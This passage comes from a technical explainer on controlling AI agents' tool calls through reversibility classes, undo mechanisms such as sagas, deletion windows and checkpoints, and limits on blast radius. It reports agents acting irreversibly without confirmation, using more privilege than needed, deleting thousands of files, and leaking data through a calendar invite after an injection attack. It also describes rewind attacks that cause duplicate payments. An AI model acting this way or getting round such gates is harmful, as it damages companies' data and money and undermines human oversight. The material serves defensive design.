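A company could avoid most of this work by letting its agent read anything and requiring a person to approve every change. Under that rule, the agent could use 333 of the registry's 536 tools without approval. Classifying all 536 tools and letting the agent use those in R1 alone as well would raise the total to 364, only 31 more.

The result was similar when Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs. Their gate asked for approval about as often as a read/write rule did. The classes are more useful among the 203 tools that change something, because they separate the 115 irreversible tools from the other 88, which a company could reasonably put under lighter controls, such as a budget for compensable actions.

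### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many tools already have rough labels. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let a server attach four hints to each tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as indicating whether a tool only reads data, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with outside services, for example by sending email. The guide adds that software may approve read-only tools without asking the user. But the server's operator writes the hints, and under the specification they are untrusted unless the source is trusted.

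Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their own classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches outside services becomes R4. Among the rest, a destructive tool becomes R3 and a non-destructive one R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint indicates whether the effect can be remedied at a known cost.

The researchers could compare hints with registry labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them (24.5%). The hints gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower class in 33. Most of the differences came from the rule about outside services, with the hints giving R4 and the registry a lower class in 81 cases. If the registry is right, a company that relied on the hints would mainly ask for too many approvals. The opposite error is rarer but more serious. Ten tools that the registry labels R4 had hints that mapped them to R0, so software that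 relied on the hints might run them without asking for approval.

The registry's labels are draft judgements, so these differences don't show that the hints are wrong. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a census of 98,291 tools that similarly found the hints to be common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

The word "destructive" is part of the trouble, because deleting a file that has a backup is reversible, while sending an email is irreversible even though it destroys nothing. Kovalenko and Redchych avoid this by defining the word by consequences. They sort calls into pure (a calculation), read, write and destructive, and a call is destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

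Better labels don't remove the need for a gate. In tests by Kovalenko and Redchych, a small model deleted or sent something 94 times without confirmation, despite instructions to confirm irreversible actions first.

### Why people classify the same action differently

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. But Waghmare and Sufi class sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

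The two schemes address different problems. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions while an agent is working, and they call an action compensable if a further step leads to a result that fits the new instructions. For example, if the agent has announced a meeting for Tuesday and the user moves it to Wednesday, the agent can send a second email with the new date. But a second email can't undo sending the customer list to the wrong person. A gate has to decide before anyone knows which kind of mistake an email contains, so it should treat any mistake as the worse kind unless it can check the contents. Waghmare and Sufi do this by classifying each call by its most serious effect.

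Sources disagree less about the extremes. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies clearing a draft text field as reversible and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues also classify settled payments as irreversible.

Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and rated all but two Stripe tools, for which there was too little evidence about how they worked. He rated the first nine individually, then approved AI-proposed ratings for the other 139 in batches. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for six.

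| Registry label | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

At the two ends of the scale, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders would observe a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. They also acknowledge that their scheme needs a clearer line between a deliberate disclosure and an incidental notification, such as the alert a colleague gets when a file changes.

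The $4,000 venue booking shows how easily this happens. Free cancellation by phone makes it look like R1. But the venue's staff have seen the booking and may have turned away another customer, which suggests R2 at zero cost. Cancelling also depends on someone at the venue answering the phone, which could make it R3.

The 50.7% agreement was low partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was greatest. If the sample had matched the make-up of the registry, the same pattern of ratings would have given about 74% agreement. Neither figure measures the registry's accuracy, because the only reviewer was an author who saw the AI's suggestions first, and nobody had independently established the correct answers.

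The result for R1 still matters because R1 is the only class of changes that the default controls let an agent make without asking, and the reviewer accepted only one of the 31 R1 labels. The paper's recovery experiments also revealed an exception to the R1 label for Git commits. A company should therefore test R1 labels on its own systems before it lets an agent make those changes without asking.

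### Searching for a way back

A class label doesn't specify how to undo an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a reverse plan before each call and refuses the call if it can't find a good enough one. The gate relies on a list, written by hand for each domain, that uses five relations to describe what can undo what. It doesn't consult a language model.

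| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect if a condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action undoes most of it, at a known loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The effect reaches someone outside the system | 0 |

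Here w is the list-writer's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1. The loss is also a fraction, such as a cancellation fee divided by the price. In the airline domain, changing the baggage on a reservation counts as bounded reversibility, changing flights for a fare difference as compensation, and emailing a travel certificate as an external side effect. No airline tool has an exact inverse, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number.

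When the agent proposes a sequence of calls, POLAR works backwards from the last one, looking for an action that would undo each call. It checks any conditions against the current database, not the agent's account of it. If it can assemble a complete reverse plan, the plan's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the score 0. The gate blocks any plan that scores below 0.80.

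Suppose the only way to undo a booking is to cancel it at a 10% loss, and w is 0.95. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the booking passes. With a 25% loss, the score is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and the gate blocks it. At this confidence level, the largest acceptable loss is just under 16%.

The formula gives a 10% loss the same score on a $40 booking as on a $40,000 one, so a company would still need a spending cap. Because only the weakest step counts, a plan with ten bookings that would each lose 10% gets the same score as a plan with one. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between plans that have already passed. The score also combines doubt about the list with the cost of recovery. Somebody could resolve the doubt by checking the list entry, but the fee would remain.

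Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six small and mid-sized models. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Results were best for the airline, where four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18. The two models that did best without the gate got worse with it. In retail, only one model improved, and the largest loss was 0.24.

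Even the airline gains may have little to do with reverse plans. In a separate test of one model, the researchers removed every relation except exact inverses. Since the airline tools have none, the gate refused almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may score better simply because the gate stops it from making changes.

The reward also doesn't measure harm prevented. Nobody judged whether the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked would have done any damage, or whether the customer had authorized them. Customers had probably authorized many of them, since the calls it blocked most often in retail were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers routinely ask for. The same scoring counts transferring a customer to a human agent as an external side effect and gives it 0, although it is often the most cautious thing an agent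 can do.

These problems come largely from refusing the call instead of asking about it. A customer may want a return even though it can't be undone. POLAR has a mode that asks the user to confirm, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted. For a company that already uses R0 to R4, the search might be more useful for informing the approver, by showing the proposed reverse plan or the step for which none exists. Waghmare and Sufi note that the two systems could be combined, but they haven't tested this.

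## Making actions undoable and testing the undo

A company can make file deletions reversible by keeping backups. If its storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the company can more reasonably let an agent delete files without asking, because it has that long to restore them. The company can therefore give an agent more authority by improving the undo, even if the model is no more reliable than before.

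How much it helps to copy files before an agent changes them depends on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted 1,904 points at which their gate would have required approval. They then assumed that the company copied private files before the agent added to them, so that those calls no longer needed approval. The count fell by one, to 1,903. Most of the recorded work was customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, and undoing a booking or a refund takes other methods than restoring a copy of a file.

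### Copies, delays and staging

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and a version history keeps each earlier version as people make changes. Both let someone restore an earlier state, but a snapshot can be out of date. If a company copies its database at midnight and restores it at 5 p.m. to undo one bad edit, it loses everything else people entered that day. Copying only the affected record, just before the agent changes it, avoids most of that loss.

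Soft deletion marks an item as deleted and hides it, then permanently removes it after a set period. Until then, removing the mark restores the item. Soft deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, so it would not help if an agent replaced every address in a customer list with the wrong one.

With delayed sending, the mail system holds a message for a while before sending it. Gmail's limit of 30 seconds is long enough for a person who notices a typing error, but too short for an agent whose work somebody checks once an hour. A company could hold the agent's mail for longer, but replies would be slower. Time-locks delay other actions in the same way.

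Staging lets an agent work on a private copy, such as a draft or a separate branch of a code repository, and then publish the result in one step, called the commit. Before the commit, undoing the work means throwing away the copy. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a change to an outside system is reversible if the agent staged it, and otherwise needs a compensating action. In the paper's main example, several coding agents remove an outdated setting from the web framework Django, and nothing leaves their shared workspace until the last step, when the finished branch is submitted for review.

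The copy can go out of date while the agent works on it. In the Django example, one agent deletes an attribute that another agent's code still reads, and the problem appears only when the combined tests fail. When Mraz and colleagues ran the agents in parallel, the job took about 40% less time than running them sequentially, but the code was faulty. They then had the planning model identify the dependencies it had missed. The repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. So the software should check before a commit whether anything the agent relied on has changed.

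### Compensating in reverse order

Some steps take effect immediately and can't be staged. For jobs made of such steps, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a pattern called the saga in 1987. It divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

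*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to AI agents that book a trip. The agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It can then replan the affected part of the trip.

Suppose cancelling the train costs $20, the Berlin hotel nothing and the flight $150. A full hotel would then cost the company $170. If the agents had tried to book both hotels first, they would have found the problem while cancelling was still free. It is generally safer to start with the steps that are cheap to cancel and leave the non-refundable ones until last. This isn't always possible. SagaLLM books flights before it settles the hotels because the hotel dates depend on the flights.

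The cost of cancelling one booking can rise while the agent waits for another, so SagaLLM records cancellation policies and deadlines along with the booking references.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four language models scheduling problems, such as getting friends to a wedding on time, and then introduced a disruption. When an accident tripled travel times near the airport, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o failed to replan correctly, while OpenAI's o1 produced a workable but overcautious schedule. DeepSeek's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed steps can't compensate for them, so this is decent evidence for keeping the log outside the model. The tests provide little evidence about whether the compensations work. Chang and Geng didn't test their own system, SagaLLM, on real bookings,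 and they give no success rate for it.

Kang and colleagues later tried an adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation list on the customer-service tasks they used for their own gate, POLAR. By their reported averages, the adaptation raised task reward in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, compared with 8 for POLAR. They don't treat the adaptation as a faithful reproduction of SagaLLM.

### Deletion windows in the cloud

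Cloud providers have put a lot of work into delayed deletion, particularly for encryption keys. Without the key, nobody can read the data it protects. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, doesn't record how much data a customer has encrypted with each key, so an agent about to delete an apparently unused key may have no easy way to find out what data would become unreadable.

AWS makes customers wait before it deletes a key. AWS's *DeleteSecret* documentation describes a similar waiting period for secrets, which are stored credentials such as passwords. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* explains that customers can schedule a key's destruction but can't destroy it immediately, and *Key version states* gives the permitted range of waiting periods. The periods for Azure, and for storage and projects on all three services, are those in force in 2025.

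| What someone deletes | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 7–30 days, default 30 | 7–90 days, default 90 | 1–120 days, default 30 |
| Secret | 7–30 days, default 30 | 7–90 days, default 90 | None by default; optional delay for versions of a secret |
| Storage object | No fixed period; old versions remain if versioning is on | 1–365 days if soft deletion is on | 7–90 days, default 7, unless switched off |
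| Project or nearest equivalent | 90 days after closing an account | 30–90 days after cancelling a subscription | 30 days |

The differences within a row matter to anyone writing one rule for several providers. A deleted file could be restorable for a week on Google Cloud but unrecoverable on AWS if nobody has turned on versioning. Administrators can also change many of these settings, so an action's class depends on the company's configuration as well as the provider.

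An AWS key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, though it still exists. This is sensible because a program that needs the key will fail while there is still time to cancel. The company can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait. But the warning may not come, because some programs hold a separate data key that keeps working for a while. And if the key is a public and private pair, people who have downloaded the public half can keep encrypting files with it without getting an error. After the deletion, nobody can decrypt those files.

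The right length for a window depends on how long a mistake takes to show. A monthly job may not need a deleted key for four weeks, so a seven-day window could close before anything failed. The earlier formula for the average unrecoverable loss, H = q·r + (1 − q)·D, can roughly estimate what the extra time is worth. Suppose rebuilding a deleted data set costs $20,000, restoring it costs $50, and staff notice 90% of mistaken deletions within seven days and 99% within thirty. H is then about $2,045 with a seven-day window and $250 with a thirty-day one. Storage for the extra 23 days would usually cost far less than the difference, unless deletions are frequent or the data sets are very large.

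### Keeping the agent away from the purge

An undo window protects the company only if the agent can't skip it. AWS's tool for deleting secrets has an optional argument, ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery, that skips the window and deletes the secret permanently. Ordinary and permanent deletion use the same tool and the same permission, so the gate has to refuse any call that includes this argument.

A caller can also shorten the window to seven days. On Google Cloud, whoever creates a key sets its waiting period, which nobody can change afterwards. An agent that creates its own keys could choose the one-day minimum. An organisation can prevent this by enforcing a longer minimum for all its keys.

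The agent also shouldn't have the right to purge deleted items, remove old versions or snapshots, switch off versioning, or close the account. Neither should any account whose password the agent can read. Otherwise an agent told to reduce storage costs might delete large backups that nobody has opened for months, and then make an ordinary mistake that only those backups could have fixed.

Deletion protection is a setting on a database, server or other resource that makes the provider reject any request to delete it until somebody turns the setting off. If the agent is allowed to change the setting, the protection only adds a step, and a capable agent that gets an error message may well take that step to finish its task. If only an administrator is allowed to change it, the agent can't delete the resource on its own.

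Write-once storage keeps files from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS offers it in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, but in compliance mode nobody can, including the account's owner. Compliance mode is the stronger defence against an agent that has acquired an administrator's rights, but it also preserves the agent's mistakes. If the agent writes the customer list to the locked store, the company can't remove it early, even if a customer has a legal right to have their data erased.

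It can make sense to let the agent restore deleted items, because this is less dangerous than letting it purge them. But restoring can also bring back things that should have stayed deleted. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets. Someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot, and the token reappeared when they restored the snapshot.

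### STRATUS, an agent with an undo stack

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services without asking a person, and made undo a condition of that authority. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to repair it. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it. Each attempted repair has these steps:

1. The software records the current state and prevents any other agent from making changes.
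2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Before each change, the software puts a record of the affected resource on a stack.
3. The software compares the severity of the fault before and after.
4. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent works back through the stack, most recent change first. Otherwise the changes stay.

Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines:

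μ = w₁·(alerts) + w₂·(violations) + w₃·(unhealthy machines)

In one example, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the old version and severity returns to 15. In another, the agent moves work off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, and the changes stay. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as severity rose would have prevented that repair.

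STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo after a failed repair, then try again | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
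| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

Retrying by itself solved one more problem, and retrying from a clean state solved seven more. The percentages are imprecise with only 13 problems, but the gap is large. It suggests that undo makes an agent more useful as well as safer, since a failed attempt no longer spoils the next one. The full system took about 11 times as long as the single-attempt version and cost $0.88 per problem instead of $0.16.

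The guarantee that a repair never leaves the system worse depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard for effects outside the cloud platform. The guarantee also covers only the state after each attempt, so customers who tried to use the service while severity was at 30 would still have seen it fail. And since severity counts alerts and outages, the software would keep a change that corrupted data without causing either.

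### Restoring the agent without repeating its actions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's own state, including its conversation and working files, so that a user can rewind it after an error. Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse what the agent did to outside systems. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent now has no memory of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

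Banks and other services normally catch such repeats with an idempotency key, a reference number that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same number, the service doesn't carry it out again. But the agent in this example generates the number itself, and after the restore it generates a different one, so the bank treats the second payment as new.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. An attacker who runs a receipt service that the agent calls after paying could cause repeated payments by returning a reply that crashes the agent each time.

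In another test, a manager approved the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent received a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewound the agent to the moment when it still held the token and told it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

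Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded answer and the call isn't executed again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built ACRFence when they described it, and the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up with a formal specification of how checkpoints should behave, tests of five frameworks against it, and a working repair.

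Repeats can also happen without a checkpoint, when a service carries out a request but loses the connection before confirming it, and the agent tries again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription, mostly with two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases that they could otherwise complete. Retrying produced a duplicate in 53.3% of trials.

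Adding idempotency keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because most of the simulated services ignored the keys. In the three workflows whose services did check them, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. A log on the agent's side helped very little because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the service had acted on it. An organisation should find out which services check for repeats before it lets an agent retry calls to them. If a service doesn't, the agent should look up whether the first request succeeded or ask a person.

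### When somebody else has changed something since

STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, which avoids a difficulty that can arise in an office, where a colleague may edit the same file an hour after the agent does. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited it. In every case, they got the same result for all four versions of the file, which differed in characters and line endings.

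| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

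The three-way merge compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. This comparison shows which differences came from the colleague. When both edits affect the same line, the merge can't separate them, and a person has to decide.

Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, and somebody then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the row. This undo succeeded by the planning definition of reversibility, because it returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted. A safer version of the undo checked for new rows first and deleted the table only if it found none.

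The tool made each change to an existing record permanent before returning, so the database's rollback command could not reverse it. The researchers instead saved the old value and restored it only if the record still contained what the agent had written. This undo worked when somebody had since edited a different record, but did nothing if they had edited the same one.

Even with Git's version history, the documented way to undo an agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) can fail. The method moves the branch back by one commit, which ordinarily restored everything the researchers measured. But if a colleague had committed something in the meantime, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost the markers of the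 pending merge. Without them, Git would not record that the next commit joined two lines of work.

A test of closing a browser tab showed that a lot can depend on details the tool's name doesn't reveal. The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and used the browser's command to reopen it.

| How the page handled the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | All text returned | All text returned | No text returned |
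| Plain text box, saved in the browser after every edit | All text returned | All text returned | All text returned |
| Plain text box, saved after the first edit only | All text returned | All text returned | Only the first edit returned |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | No text returned | No text returned | No text returned |

Opening the page's address again, instead of reopening the closed tab, lost the unsaved text in all three browsers. A company that wants its agent to close tabs without asking would do best to use pages that save every edit.

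These experiments used a few artificial files and drafts, so they show that an undo can fail in these ways but not how often it does. The later edits always came after the agent had finished. Nobody tested what happens if a colleague is typing while the undo runs.

### A test for a claimed undo

A company can test an undo before it relies on it, using a disposable copy of the real system:

1. Record the state, including things close to the target that the action might disturb, such as pending merges, related tables and access rights.
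2. Have the agent act, with the same tool and permissions that it will have in live use.
3. Have another person change something. Run the test once with a change elsewhere in the same file or table, and once with a change to the same line or record.
4. Undo the agent's action from the account that would do so in a real incident, so that missing permissions come to light.
5. Check that the agent's change has gone and that the other person's change is still there.
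6. Repeat the test near the end of the undo window.

If both people have changed the same line, an undo that stops and flags the conflict is safe. But recovery then needs a person, so the company shouldn't treat the action as restorable (R1) where such overlaps are common. An undo that silently erases the other person's change has failed, even if it restores the original exactly.

Another useful test is to cut the connection just after the undo takes effect and see whether the software repeats the undo. Repeating it is harmless if it only removes a deletion mark, but a repeated refund would pay the customer twice.

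Waghmare and Sufi didn't test expiring windows, so the last step of the procedure has the least published evidence behind it. A company can test such a window quickly, because AWS's shortest one for deleting a key is seven days. The company can encrypt a test file, schedule the key's deletion, confirm that the file no longer opens, and cancel the deletion on the sixth day. AWS returns the key in a disabled state, so the file still won't open until somebody with permission enables the key.

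## Measuring how far an action reaches and how new it is

An undo that passes every test can still come too late to prevent harm. Suppose an agent suspends 30,000 live customer accounts by mistake, and staff restore them all 20 minutes later. The customers have lost a combined 10,000 hours of access, and some may have missed a payment or an appointment. An email that gives one supplier the wrong meeting time can't be unsent, but it reaches only one person, who can read a correction. A gate based only on reversibility would treat the email as more dangerous than the suspension.

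### Credential reach and call reach

Blast radius can mean either credential reach or call reach. Credential reach is everything the agent could touch with its passwords, keys and permissions. Call reach is what one call would touch, given its arguments.

Suppose a company keeps 30,000 customer accounts in a database and asks an agent to delete its programmers' test accounts. The agent calls a deletion tool with the filter "email address ends in @test.example", and three accounts match. If the agent leaves the filter empty, all 30,000 match. The credential reach is 30,000 in both cases, because the agent has the right to delete any account. The call reach is 3 with the filter and 30,000 without it.

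To compute credential reach, the company lists everything the agent's credentials let it read or change, then keeps adding whatever those things give access to until the list stops growing. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, describes a similar method for finding every resource a user can access in a graph of permissions. If the clean-up agent can also read a settings file containing the password to the company's mailing service, its reach includes everyone on the mailing list.

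The set of tools can also grow while the agent works. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) found that a snapshot at the start of the session captured only 30% of one coding agent's tools. If a tool can schedule later actions, an agent that looks idle may already have arranged a deletion.

Credential reach shows what the company could lose if every other control failed, so the company should use it to decide which credentials to give the agent. The gate can use call reach to distinguish a safe use of a tool from a dangerous one.

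### Limiting what the credentials can reach

AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission they give it, regardless of why they granted that permission. The company should therefore ask which accounts it could bear to lose, as well as which ones the clean-up agent needs to delete.

Least privilege means granting only the permissions that a task requires. The clean-up agent would get permission to delete only accounts marked as tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends the principle to the data that a tool returns and the authority that an agent passes on to other agents.

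Most organisations grant far more permissions than their users and programs need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities, meaning users and programs, used only 1% of their permissions. Another analysis found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. People seldom use these extra permissions, but agents might. In tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

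A permissions boundary caps what other policies can grant. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's boundary covers only storage, monitoring and server services. If someone later gives her permission to create users, she still can't create them, because both the policy and the boundary must allow a request. But a resource's own policy can sometimes grant access that the boundary doesn't mention, so a company should explicitly deny anything the agent must never touch. An administrator who can create users may also be able to create one with access to files that the administrator can't open.

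Separate cloud accounts, meaning containers for resources and permissions rather than logins, divide the resources themselves. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, points out that one credential reached both the development and live databases in Lemkin's incident with Replit. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends putting workloads in separate accounts, with organisation-wide policies that cap permissions in each. If the clean-up agent has credentials only for an account that holds test customers, it can't delete a live customer even when its filter is empty.

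Temporary credentials limit how long the agent has access. AWS's sample code requests read-only credentials that last an hour. With just-in-time elevation, the agent normally lacks a permission and requests it when needed. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* explains that an administrator sets who may request a role, for how long, and whether anyone has to approve the request. The requester can limit the request to particular resources and give up the role early. Google Cloud also lets companies appoint agents as approvers, and these agents can check a request against a support ticket. That saves time, but the check gives no protection if the requesting agent can write the ticket.

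A software agent can take many actions in an hour. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that speed, an agent could delete about 1.7 million files before a one-hour credential expired.

Rate limits and quotas slow an agent down, but a limit of 100 calls an hour wouldn't stop the empty filter from deleting all 30,000 accounts, because that takes one call. The quota should count accounts instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests combining rate limits with sandboxes, network restrictions and budget caps. It notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

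A budget can also cover a whole session. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource a blast-radius value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total of what the agent has used. A separate limit covers irreversible effects. The agent can reach a resource r only if it has permission and

blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_used

If the budget β_max is 1 and the agent has used 0.5, it can still use a test database with a value of 0.1 but not a customer database with a value of 0.6. If it delegates work to another agent, that agent inherits the amount already used, so delegation can't enlarge the reach. But the value is set for each resource rather than each call, so deleting 3 accounts from the customer database would use as much of the budget as deleting 30,000.

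### A cloud policy in plain words

AWS publishes a policy for agents that use its own Model Context Protocol servers. In plain words, it has two rules:

- Allow the holder to list and read every file in the company's cloud storage.
- Refuse any request to delete a file or a storage bucket (a top-level container for files) if the request came through an AWS-managed server for agents.

AWS marks such requests automatically, and the caller can't forge or remove the mark. A developer can therefore share a role with an agent but reserve permission to delete files for themselves.

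However, the policy covers only one of the agent's routes to the files. Many coding agents can also run shell commands, and a deletion command goes straight to AWS without the mark. AWS acknowledges this and relies on the role's permissions for that route. If the role has no permission to delete, the agent can't delete by either route. The policy also lets the agent read everything, so it doesn't prevent disclosure.

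Companies should also check that old bans still work, because AWS says rules that deny the older "aws-mcp" actions no longer have any effect. A simple test is to tell the agent to delete a disposable file.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a broader policy that blocks every agent tool not marked read-only, including unmarked tools. The policy depends on the marks being accurate, but Waghmare and Sufi's comparison suggested that they may understate a tool's effects.

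### Counting what a call would touch

The gate can measure the call reach of a deletion by first running the agent's filter as a search:

1. The gate runs the filter without changing anything and counts the matches.
2. It compares the count with a limit for that tool, such as 50. The call with three matches goes ahead. The call with 30,000 goes to a person, with a sample of the accounts.
3. It saves the matching account numbers and deletes exactly those accounts, instead of running the filter again.

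The third step matters because a new account might match the filter in the meantime. The gate should count the matching accounts, since an agent that wrote the wrong filter may also be wrong about how many accounts it matches. *The Expensive-to-Undo Tool Taxonomy*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends showing the approver the rows or files that would be deleted. The approver is then approving the effect of the call, not just the agent's description of it.

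A dry run rehearses an action without changing anything, but not every dry run measures the action's reach. The dry-run option for AWS's virtual servers only checks whether the caller has permission. The plan command in Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources, measures reach by listing what Terraform would create, change or destroy. If a tool has no option like Terraform's and the gate can't count the affected items another way, it is safest to assume that the call could touch everything the tool's credentials allow.

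A count also has to include the records and people affected beyond an action's direct target. Deleting three accounts may automatically delete hundreds of linked orders. An email to one person may have 30,000 customers' details attached. Making a storage bucket public changes one setting but opens the files to everyone on the internet, which is why AWS lets companies preview public access before granting it.

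Recipients can also appear in calls to unexpected tools. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a test in which a defence had removed the agent's email tool, and the agent instead leaked the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for emails, so it recorded no successful attacks. Owiredu-Ashley's scoring found the leak because it checked for the attacker's address in the arguments of every tool that could make changes.

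When the effects spread through connected systems, a simulation can estimate them. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, which tests a proposed repair on a simplified copy of a cloud application. Its blast radius for an action a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s|a)

The sum covers services up to three connections away. The weight w(s) is a service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of a simulated minute in which the service is much slower or returns many more errors. Suppose a restart disrupts checkout (weight 0.8) for half the minute and search (weight 0.3) for a third of it. B is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.5.

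In 500 trials on a test social network, repairs by a model acting directly disrupted 25.6% of previously healthy services. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2%, but added about eight seconds per action and sent 35% of actions to a person. Part of the improvement came from restricting the model to five types of action, which by itself reduced disruption to 14.2%. GuardedAct's simulation needs a complete map of which services depend on which, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-changing system may not have one.

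### How new an action is

An action can be new because the agent is using a tool for the first time, writing to a new recipient, handling an unusual quantity or acting at an odd hour. If an agent that has never deleted more than five accounts at once asks to delete 30,000, the request stands out even if nobody has set a limit on deletions.

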